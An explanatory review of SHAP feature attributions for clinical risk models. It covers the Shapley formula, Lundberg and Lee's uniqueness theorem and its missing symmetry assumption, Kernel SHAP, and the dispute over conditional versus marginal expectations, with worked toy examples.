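# SHAP values in clinical risk prediction: what Lundberg and colleagues claim and what is contested

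## Clinical risk models and the problem SHAP was meant to solve

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of a statistical model one at a time. It starts from the model's average prediction, the base value, and divides the difference between that average and one patient's prediction among the model's inputs, such as age, blood pressure and a laboratory result. Each input's share is its SHAP value. The method for dividing the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to split a group's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and his supervisor Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They and their colleagues later used it to explain predictions of death, worsening kidney disease and low blood oxygen during surgery. Many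 medical researchers have since adopted SHAP, and the meaning of its values is still disputed.

### Risk scores, trees and sums of trees

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient, called features, to estimate the probability of an event, such as death within 28 days or a complication after an operation. Some models need very few features. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses age, sex, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine to estimate the chance that a person with chronic kidney disease will go on to kidney failure. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) gives this equation as an example of a conventional model. Surgical models often use far more features. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues,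 2026) reviewed 190 studies that predict surgical outcomes from electronic records, with features ranging from past diagnoses to ventilator settings and blood loss during surgery.

Traditional risk scores are mostly sums. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives each feature one coefficient that is the same for every patient, so a doctor can look up the coefficients to see why a patient scores high. However, the model cannot give low blood pressure more weight in a patient with a racing pulse unless somebody adds that combination by hand.

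Decision trees handle combinations of features naturally. Each fork in a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the patient left or right, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a toy tree with two features. Patients with both fever and cough get a risk score of 80, and everybody else gets 0. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20, so a patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above average. The tree is easy to follow, but it is not obvious how to divide those 60 points between fever and cough, because neither symptom raises the score without the other.

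Single trees tend to predict crudely, so practitioners combine many. A random forest grows each tree on a different random resample of the patients and averages the results. Gradient boosting fits a small tree, then fits another to the remaining errors and adds its output to the running total. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Dong and colleagues found random forests in 115 of their 190 studies and XGBoost, a popular boosting program, in 64.

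The finished boosted model is a sum of trees, which is hard to interpret because each tree can use many features. For a speed test, Lundberg and colleagues used a model of 1,000 trees, each ten forks deep, over 100 features. Such a model can have about a million leaves, and a prediction for one patient can require up to 10,000 comparisons. Age may appear at hundreds of forks, with a different threshold at each, and its effect at any fork depends on the forks above it. No single number in the model therefore gives the effect of age. A printout of the model would describe the calculation completely and exactly, but a clinician could not use it at the bedside.

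Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that simpler models are less accurate, and that large datasets have widened the gap. SHAP is needed only where a complex model predicts well enough to justify using it over a simpler one, and the medical evidence for the premise is mixed. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed models for adults with sepsis and found 17 direct comparisons with the severity scores that intensive care doctors already use. The comparisons used the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). The machine-learning models scored a median of 0.108 higher, with results ranging from slightly worse to 0.203 better. That is a large gain, but the comparison was with bedside scores,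 not with a regression fitted to the same data. The advantage can disappear when the comparison is with regression. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of late arrival at hospital after a stroke, complex models and logistic regression separated patients about equally well. The investigators concluded that regression estimates might be more useful to health services than algorithmic explanations.

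### Contributions in log-odds

A risk must lie between 0 and 100%, but a sum of tree outputs can fall outside that range. Boosted models for yes-or-no outcomes therefore usually add tree outputs on the log-odds scale and convert the total to a probability at the end. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds.

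A contribution of +0.7 multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 2. For a patient at 2% risk, the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.020. Doubling them gives 0.041, a risk of about 4%. For a patient at 30% risk, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and doubling them gives 0.86, a risk of about 46%. The same contribution therefore adds about 2 percentage points to the first patient's risk and 16 to the second's. A contribution of −0.7 halves the odds, which would lower the second patient's risk from 30% to about 18%.

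A SHAP value means little until the reader knows its scale. SHAP values for a random forest are often in probabilities, because the forest averages probabilities. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use SHAP to explain a forest that predicts coronary artery disease. For one patient the values sum to −0.19, which puts the prediction 19 percentage points below the average of roughly 53%. They also describe this as a risk about 36% lower, which is the same gap relative to the average, and a careless reader could confuse the two figures.

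### One patient, the whole model, the disease

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. The five-point difference consists of +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a population, for example which features move its predictions most and in which direction. In logistic regression, a single table of coefficients provides both kinds of explanation. Software for tree models has long offered global rankings of features, but a typical ranking does not explain why a particular patient has a high score, and it often leaves out whether a feature raises or lowers risk.

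SHAP starts by explaining individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2016) already gave the reasoning in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, where they argued that nobody can summarise a complex model briefly, but its treatment of a single case may be simple enough to describe.

Neither sort of explanation is about the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known risk model that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of complications. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treat such patients aggressively and the treatment works. A faithful explanation of that model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor who took this as a fact about asthma could do harm. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, warn that a feature may have a large SHAP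 value because of confounding (something else that affects both the feature and the outcome) or a quirk of the data. A faithful explanation can still reveal the asthma problem before anyone relies on the model.

### The papers and their claims

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained predictions with Shapley values before Lundberg and Lee did, estimating the values by sampling. In their 2016 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee extended this method under the name "expectation Shapley values" and argued that several rival techniques approximated these values, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. They demonstrated the method on a model of 2,000 boosted trees that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Viewed side by side, the individual explanations showed marital status as the strongest predictor, which led Lundberg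 and Lee to suspect that many people had reported a joint income.

The 2017 paper gave SHAP values their name, placed six existing methods in one family, and proved that only one member of the family has a certain set of desirable properties. In the 2018 hypoxaemia study, Lundberg and a group including anaesthetists built Prescience, which warns of low blood oxygen during surgery and displays the reasons for each warning. The first tree paper, also from 2018, introduced Tree SHAP, an algorithm for computing the values quickly in tree models. A longer paper on trees, published in a journal in 2020, presents the TreeExplainer software and applies it to mortality in the general US population, the progression of chronic kidney disease, and the monitoring of a hospital's model over time. An earlier version of that paper is a chapter of Lundberg's 2019 dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning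 for Science and Medicine*.

Four claims run through this work.

- Credit has a unique fair division. Among explanations that add up contributions feature by feature, only Shapley values match the prediction exactly, give nothing to absent features, and never cut a feature's credit when the model changes to rely on it more.
- For trees, the values are exact and cheap. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from the 1,000-tree model above in 0.08 seconds.
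- Local explanations, collected over a whole dataset, yield an understanding of the model as a whole.
- The explanations help clinicians. Lundberg reports that anaesthetists anticipated adverse events significantly better with Prescience than without it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A proof can settle the uniqueness claim if one accepts its premises, and timing the algorithm and checking its calculations can settle most of the claim about trees. Understanding and clinical benefit depend on what people do with the numbers, which can't be established by mathematical proof.

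### How common SHAP has become

Researchers who explain a clinical model built on tabular data now often use SHAP. How many explain their models at all varies enormously by field. The sepsis, surgery and kidney reviews give usable counts, as do two scoping reviews, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* and *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*. The latter covers models that predict health outcomes from habits such as diet and exercise.

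| Review | Studies | With any explanation method | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazza and colleagues (sepsis in intensive care) | 75 | 64 (85%) | most frequent method, no count |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 | 61 (50%) | 9 |
| *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 65 | 22 (34%) | 21 |
| Dong and colleagues (surgery) | 190 | 56 (29%) | 26 |
| Suleiman and colleagues (chronic kidney disease) | 169 | 16 (9%) | 7 |

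The rows are not strictly comparable, because the reviews differ in what they count as an explanation and in the dates they cover. In the palliative care review, 45 of the 61 studies offered rankings of feature importance, which other reviews might not have counted. Dong and colleagues published in 2026 but searched only up to June 2023, so their figure probably understates current practice in surgery. The lifestyle review found a marked rise in the use of SHAP during 2025.

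Some of the spread still looks real. Sepsis researchers work mostly from the same large public databases of intensive care records, and boosting was the main model in 44 of the 75 studies. Mazza and colleagues suggest that boosting is popular there partly because it fits well with SHAP. If so, the explanation method is already influencing which models people build. In the kidney literature, by contrast, 60 of the 169 studies reuse one public dataset of 400 cases, and 122 classify disease that is already present rather than predict future outcomes. Many of these studies mainly compare how well algorithms perform, and no clinician is waiting for an explanation of the results. Studies in other areas often lack explanations too. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* found no explanation method in 52.2% of studies.

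Even in sepsis prediction, where explaining the model is almost routine, researchers mostly use explanations to rank features across the whole dataset. Mazza and colleagues found that few of the 75 studies tied an explanation to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did, and only three included any prospective evaluation.

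## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

In the toy tree, a patient with both fever and cough scores 80, against an average of 20. If a doctor learns about the fever first, the expected score rises from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with fever also have a cough. Learning about the cough then raises it from 40 to 80. In this order fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40, and in the opposite order the amounts swap. SHAP averages the two orders and credits each symptom with 30 points. With more features, SHAP still reveals them one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

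### Explanations that add up

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model that stands in for the large one on a single case. It has one switch for each of the M features, written z′<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent:

g(z′) = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub>z′<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>z′<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>M</sub>z′<sub>M</sub>

Here φ<sub>0</sub> is the base value and φ<sub>i</sub> is the attribution of feature i. The original model has no switches for turning features off, so every method of this kind also needs a rule for doing so. The six methods that Lundberg and Lee grouped together all produce additive explanations of this form.

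| Method | Models it explains | How it turns a feature off |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | any | sets a word count to 0, or replaces a patch of an image with the average of its neighbours |
| DeepLIFT | neural networks | substitutes a reference value that the user picks |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | neural networks | substitutes 0 |
| Shapley regression values | linear models | retrains the model without the feature |
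| Shapley sampling values | any | averages predictions over values drawn from the training data |
| Quantitative Input Influence | any | averages over drawn values, in nearly the same way |

Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence already divided credit among a model's inputs by Shapley's method. LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation did not, and much of "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (2017) argues that they should.

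### The Shapley formula

Let S be a set of features that are already known, s the number of features in it, and v(S) what the model would predict from those features alone. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are s! ways to arrange the features before it and (M − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of M! orders in total.

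With three features, a feature comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, after either of the other two equally often. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Aaron Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, gives an invented clinical case to which they apply. An analyst puts a health worker's chance of having COVID-19 at 10% before learning anything, and at 98% after learning that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. The effect of the fever depends on what the analyst already knows:

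| Already known | Estimate before learning of the fever | Estimate after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10% | 20% | +10 | 1/3 |
| no cough | 5% | 15% | +10 | 1/6 |
| positive swab | 96% | 99% | +3 | 1/6 |
| no cough and positive swab | 93% | 98% | +5 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 7.2 percentage points. The same calculation gives the swab 84.2 points and the lack of a cough −3.3. Apart from rounding, the three credits add up to the 88-point difference between 10% and 98%.

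### A score that falls when symptoms combine

Such averages can look odd when features counteract each other. Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score that is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. The case considered here is a person with both symptoms, with the base value set to 0, the score without symptoms.

| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
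| fever first | +5 | −3 |
| cough first | −3 | +5 |
| average | +1 | +1 |

Each symptom raises the score by 5 when added first and lowers it by 3 when added second. SHAP averages the two changes, so each symptom gets a credit of +1, and the two credits add up to the score of 2. The credit is positive even though the second symptom added always lowers the score, and no single step changes the score by 1.

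### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee defend this averaging with a theorem about three properties that they think any additive explanation should have.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's actual prediction. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case to get an attribution of zero. This requirement has little effect when every patient has a value for every feature, so Fisher drops it from his restatement. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when a new model replaces an old one, if the feature adds at least as much in the new model whichever other features are present. Suppose somebody revises the sickness score so that people with both symptoms score 4 instead of 2. Fever now lowers a cougher's score by 1 instead of 3, and its effect on a person without a cough is unchanged, so its attribution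 must not fall. Its Shapley value rises from +1 to +2.

According to the theorem, only one additive explanation has all three properties for a given way of representing absent features, and its attributions are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee conclude that methods that divide credit differently must violate local accuracy or consistency.

A symptom's credit depends on how the calculation treats absent features. If the base value of the sickness score is the average over four equally common combinations of symptoms, it is 3 instead of 0, and each symptom's credit changes from +1 to −0.5. Both answers satisfy the theorem. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider the uniqueness result meaningless in practice because there are so many ways to set up the calculation and their results differ so much. That verdict is too strong, since the theorem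 does settle how to divide credit once somebody has chosen v. But a patient's prediction has no single correct set of SHAP values, because the values depend on that choice.

### The missing requirement of symmetry

The theorem adapts a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who proved that the Shapley value is the only division with three properties: the shares add up to the total, a player's share does not fall if the player's contribution to every group of other players stays the same or rises, and players who contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry). Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem because, they wrote, it is redundant when the game is a model's prediction.

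The sickness score shows that they were wrong. If fever always comes first, it gets 5 and cough gets −3. These add up to 2, so local accuracy holds. No symptom is absent, so missingness holds. Fever's credit is always the score with fever alone minus the score with no symptoms. If a revised model makes the change from adding fever at least as large in every case, this credit cannot shrink. The same reasoning applies to cough, so consistency holds too. The fixed-order rule therefore satisfies all three properties but disagrees with the Shapley values. It fails only symmetry, because fever and cough affect the score identically but get different credit.

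van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves this for any number of features. He traces the mistake to the supplement of the 2017 paper, where Lundberg and Lee argue that consistency implies symmetry. Just before their Equation 9 they swap the two features, a step that is valid only if symmetry already holds. Consistency compares one feature's credit under two models, so it gives no way to compare the credits of two different features. Fisher, who discussed the problem with the SHAP authors, finds the gap at the same line. The proof assumes, without stating it, that the names of the features cannot affect the explanation, and this assumption is stronger than symmetry.

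The Shapley formula in the printed theorem has the wrong weights because of a misprint. Van Batenburg gives a case in which the misprinted formula's attributions don't add up to the prediction. Fisher reports that the authors' errata correct the formula.

Van Batenburg repairs the theorem by adding symmetry and restricting both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, and proves that the Shapley values are then the only solution. Lee (2022) lists symmetry among the fairness axioms in her course slides. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives the original version of the theorem, with three properties and no symmetry.

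Fisher shows that any weighting of the orders in which inputs are added satisfies the three properties as Lundberg and Lee printed them. Game theorists call the divisions these weightings produce random-order values, and the Shapley value is the one in which all orders are equally likely, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains. Giving every order the same weight is therefore a further choice, although Lundberg and Lee presented it as a consequence of their properties. This changes the justification for equal weighting but doesn't change any published SHAP value.

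Sundararajan and Najmi consider symmetry a natural requirement that hardly needs defending. Fisher is less sure, because clinicians do not gather information in random order. They examine an injured arm for pain and swelling before they X-ray it, and the examination might add nothing after the X-ray. Averaging over both orders can understate the examination's contribution in practice. In the COVID-19 example, if the swab always comes last, fever gets 10 points in both remaining orders instead of 7.2.

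A finished risk model receives the whole record at once, with no feature first, so equal weights suit an explanation of the model. They are much less suitable for estimating how useful a test is on the ward. Fisher himself accepts equal weights as a reasonable default for finding faults in a model.

### Kernel SHAP and LIME

The formula requires the model's output for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so twenty features produce more than a million sets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in the 2017 paper, instead estimates all the Shapley values together from a sample of sets, using a regression that Lundberg and Lee adapted from LIME.

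LIME explains one prediction by making altered copies of the case with some features switched off, running the model on each copy, and fitting a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. A function called the kernel gives the copies different weights in the fit, and a penalty discourages complicated explanations. LIME's developers chose the kernel and the penalty by rule of thumb, and with their choices the coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

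Lundberg and Lee worked out which choices would make them Shapley values. The penalty must be zero, the errors must be squared, and a copy with s of its M features switched on must have the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, some 70 times less. The regression thus relies most on copies that show a feature nearly alone or a case with hardly anything removed. The weight is infinite when all the features are off or all are on. In practice this means that the software fixes the base value and forces the attributions to add up to the prediction, then fits the rest.

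The sickness score is simple enough to solve by hand. The two copies with a single symptom have equal weight and both score 5, so a coefficient of 5 for each symptom would fit them exactly. But the coefficients must add up to 2. The closest fit is then 1 each, the same answer as before, which misses both single-symptom scores by 4.

In the paper's first version, from May 2017, Lundberg and Lee proved this result only for up to ten features and checked it on thousands of random models with more features. The published version has a general proof, but van Batenburg finds it incomplete and gives a full one. While preparing the paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that A. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent formulation in econometrics in 1988.

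To test the method, Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP came closer to the true Shapley values with fewer runs of the model than the older sampling method did, while LIME's values could differ clearly from the true ones. This is good evidence that Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values efficiently, but not that Shapley values explain a prediction better than LIME's coefficients do. Kernel SHAP also usually fills in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones, a shortcut that can affect the results.

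### Asking people to divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee therefore turned to human judgement, reasoning that a good explanation should agree with those given by people who understand the model. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 read a story about three men who were paid as a group according to the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men got five, four and zero right, so the group made $5, which the participants divided among the men.

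The Shapley values for the story are $3, $2 and $0, the average amount each man adds across the possible joining orders. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins before the first, he adds $4 and the first adds $1. The third never adds anything. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer in each task with the output of SHAP and competing methods, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP.

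The sickness task is a weak test of the theory. Fever and cough have interchangeable roles, so anyone who treats them alike and makes the credits add up to 2 must give each +1, without needing to average over orders. The money task is a better test because an equal split among the three men, $1.67 each, differs from the Shapley answer. But it involves dividing a group's winnings, the problem Shapley devised his method to solve, and people may have different intuitions about a laboratory result in a risk model. The paper also reports only the most common answers, so readers can't tell how many participants disagreed.

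A reviewer made a similar complaint before publication. The reviews released by NIPS (2017) show that this reviewer called the claim that SHAP values are a superior form of explanation "contentious" and wrote that the two cases had been picked to favour SHAP. The reviewer offered a counterexample in which part of an image-recognition network outputs zero unless a picture matches some pattern well enough. If a picture does not match, a person might give every pixel zero credit. SHAP may give positive credit to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest, even when the picture is random noise. The reviewer still supported acceptance and later wrote that the authors had dealt with the concerns.

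Even perfect agreement in these tasks would support only limited conclusions about clinical use, because the participants knew all the rules of a game with two or three players. A clinician reading SHAP values for a model of 1,000 trees needs the explanation because they don't know the model's rules.

### Credit for joint effects

The Kernel SHAP regression missed the single-symptom scores by 4 because no sum of separate credits can reproduce an interaction, an effect that one feature has only in combination with another. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make this a general objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, starting from an older set of axioms for the Shapley value. The set includes additivity, which requires the credits for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the credits for each game. They quote a game theory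 textbook's description of additivity as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" and argue that it suits only models that are themselves sums.

Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value works well for such models. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's credit is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A logistic regression explained in log-odds has this form, so its SHAP values add little to the table of coefficients beyond a comparison with an average patient.

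Kumar and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that multiplies its features together. Suppose it has three independent features, each with an average of 0, and a patient has the values 1, 2 and 50. The prediction is 100. The expected product is 0 as long as any feature is unknown, so whichever feature is revealed last accounts for the whole 100. Averaging over all the orders gives each feature a third. Any other values with the same product would be split the same way. Raising the 1 to 2 would add 100 to the prediction, while raising the 50 to 51 would add 2, but the equal split doesn't show this difference. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative here as an equal split would be for a linear model.

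Part of this objection depends on the choice of units. If the third feature were measured in a unit fifty times larger, the patient's value would be 1 instead of 50, and a model rescaled to match would make the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi list insensitivity to such changes among the desirable properties of an attribution method. The equal split is also fair in one sense, because returning any one of the three features to its average would bring the product to 0. But it does not show which change would move the prediction most.

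Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Some beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Lipton holds that people prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, which is necessary, rather than by either mutation, which the other could have replaced. Kumar and colleagues think that splitting credit additively conflicts with this preference. The arithmetic only partly supports this. If a beetle has both mutations, and long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley value of temperature is 2/3 and that of each mutation is 1/6, so the necessary cause gets the most credit. If the beetle has only one of the mutations, temperature and the mutation get equal credit, 1/2 each.

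The best defense of SHAP concedes that attributions are what Sundararajan and Najmi call a "forced linearization" of the model. Giving each feature one number, with the numbers adding up to the prediction, requires splitting the joint effects somehow. A rule that at least preserves whatever is already additive in the model is then better than one that does not. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren and Hahn (2022) connect SHAP with a standard way of breaking a function into the separate effects of its inputs and their interactions. In this breakdown, the sickness score consists of +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for having both. SHAP assigns half of the −8 to each symptom, leaving each with a credit of +1. A reader who sees only the two credits cannot recover the −8. Lundberg and colleagues later introduced SHAP interaction values to report such joint effects separately.

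## How absent inputs are filled in

The Shapley formula uses v(S), the prediction from the features in S alone, but a finished risk model normally needs every input. Without a creatinine value, a tree cannot compare creatinine with a threshold, and a regression cannot multiply it by a coefficient. Some programs, including XGBoost, accept missing values, but they learn how to handle them from the training records, where a missing value often means that a doctor saw no reason to order the test, which is itself information about the patient. Retraining the model for every set of features would avoid the problem, but there are usually far too many sets. SHAP software therefore usually keeps the one model, fills in the absent features with values from other patients, and averages the resulting predictions, so the result depends on which patients it uses.

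### Two expectations

Let x be the patient whose prediction needs explaining, x<sub>S</sub> that patient's values for the known features, and X the record of a random patient from the population. The conditional expectation is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub> ]

This is the model's average prediction for patients who share the known values. The marginal expectation is

v(S) = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>absent</sub>) ]

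To compute the marginal expectation, the software takes every patient in the background data, replaces their values for the known features (the set S) with those of patient x, and averages the model's predictions for the altered records. If the only known feature is a low haemoglobin, the conditional expectation averages over patients who have low haemoglobin, while the marginal expectation averages over all patients after changing their haemoglobin to the low value and leaving the rest of their records unchanged.

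The two ways of filling in absent inputs give the same result when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, both still give the base value if no feature is known and the actual prediction if all are known. The choice between them can therefore change individual SHAP values but not their sum.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. A line later they replaced it with the marginal one, adding the note "assume feature independence", because the exact calculation is hard. They also offered a cruder shortcut for models that are close to linear, which is to run the model once with every absent feature at its average. Kernel SHAP normally uses the marginal expectation, so a researcher who runs it and cites the 2017 definition is describing a different calculation. (Tree SHAP also has a path-dependent form, which relies on patient counts stored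 in the trees.)

Independence is a poor assumption for medical records. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives two pairs of inputs that largely duplicate each other: creatinine and the kidney filtration rate that laboratories estimate from it, and systolic and mean arterial pressure. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that explanations that ignore dependence between inputs may be very wrong, even for a simple linear model.

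### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and a model that outputs 1 for patients over 70 with raised creatinine and 0 for everyone else.

| | Over 70 | 70 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Raised creatinine | 40 | 10 |
| Normal creatinine | 30 | 20 |

The base value is 0.40, because 40 of the 100 patients score 1. A patient with both features scores 1, which leaves 0.60 to divide between the two features. The first step is to find v for each set of known features.

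| Known | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| raised creatinine | 40 of the 50 with raised creatinine are over 70: 0.800 | 70 of all 100 are over 70: 0.700 |
| over 70 | 40 of the 70 over 70 have raised creatinine: 0.571 | 50 of all 100 have raised creatinine: 0.500 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The second step is to average each feature's contribution over the two possible orders.

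| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first | 0.800 − 0.400 = 0.400 | 0.700 − 0.400 = 0.300 |
| Creatinine second | 1 − 0.571 = 0.429 | 1 − 0.500 = 0.500 |
| **SHAP value of creatinine** | **0.414** | **0.400** |
| Age first | 0.571 − 0.400 = 0.171 | 0.500 − 0.400 = 0.100 |
| Age second | 1 − 0.800 = 0.200 | 1 − 0.700 = 0.300 |
| **SHAP value of age** | **0.186** | **0.200** |

The results are close because the features are only weakly linked. Among patients with raised creatinine, 80% are over 70, compared with 70% of all patients.

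Sundararajan and Najmi describe another way to calculate the marginal values, by comparing the patient with one background patient at a time and averaging the results. The 30 older patients with normal creatinine differ from this patient only in creatinine, so creatinine gets the full credit of 1 in those comparisons. Age gets the full credit in the comparisons with the 10 younger patients who have raised creatinine. Each feature gets half the credit in the comparisons with the 20 patients who have neither, and no credit in those with the 40 who have both. Creatinine averages (30 + 10)/100 = 0.40 and age (10 + 10)/100 = 0.20, as before. The values therefore depend on which patients are in the background data. If it contained only the 20 patients with neither feature, each feature would get 0.50.

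Some software also treats the absent features as independent of one another and draws each one separately. In the example, this lowers the base value to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and gives SHAP values of 0.425 for creatinine and 0.225 for age. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest of those they saw, although it produces the least realistic inputs.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

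The gap between the two expectations can be much wider. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) prove this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a model that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first: f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 for half of the patients, so the base value is 1/2.

For a patient with x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = 1, learning x<sub>2</sub> first under the conditional expectation also reveals x<sub>1</sub>, so the expected output rises by 1/2, from 1/2 to 1. Learning x<sub>2</sub> second adds nothing. x<sub>2</sub> gets the average of these two changes, 1/4, and x<sub>1</sub> gets the same. In general, x<sub>2</sub> gets x<sub>1</sub>/2 − 1/4, which is never zero, even though the model doesn't use x<sub>2</sub>. Under the marginal expectation, overwriting x<sub>2</sub>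 never changes the output, so x<sub>2</sub> gets 0 and x<sub>1</sub> gets the full 1/2.

This is consistent with Shapley's mathematics. The rule that a player who adds nothing to any group must get nothing applies to v, and under the conditional expectation x<sub>2</sub> changes v even though it doesn't change f.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the corresponding formula for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a coefficient β, the first still gets a conditional SHAP value of ρβx<sub>1</sub>/2, which is proportional to the correlation. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients. The fitting procedure dropped seven of the ten features, but conditional SHAP credited all seven. They worry that someone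 auditing a model for fairness might see credit for a feature such as sex and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should use the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation, rather than the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition. They argue that explaining a model means finding out how its output responds when someone sets some of its inputs, and that the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, as Aas and colleagues had.

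The two sides disagree about which values a method should compute, and their experiments add little to the argument because each side measured accuracy against its own choice of values. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. For a linear model, that is exactly the marginal SHAP value, so the conditional method could not have scored better. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy by closeness to the conditional Shapley values, which puts marginal methods at the same disadvantage.

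### What "interventional" means

Many papers call marginal SHAP values "interventional", which in medicine suggests treatment. Janzing and colleagues use the word in a narrower sense. They distinguish a real feature, such as the creatinine in a patient's blood, from the number that the software receives, and the intervention changes only the number. It amounts to typing a different creatinine value into the form and leaving every other field as it was. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(…) means setting a variable rather than observing it,

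E[ output | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ] = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>absent</sub>) ]

which is the marginal expectation. The equation needs no assumptions about physiology, because the only causal link it uses is the one from the model's inputs to its output.

A treatment that improved a patient's kidney function would lower the creatinine, but it would probably also change the potassium, the urea and the estimated filtration rate. The marginal calculation holds these fixed, so its result does not predict how the treatment would change the patient's score, let alone the patient's health. Researchers have proposed causal Shapley values for such questions, but computing them requires knowing which features affect which others.

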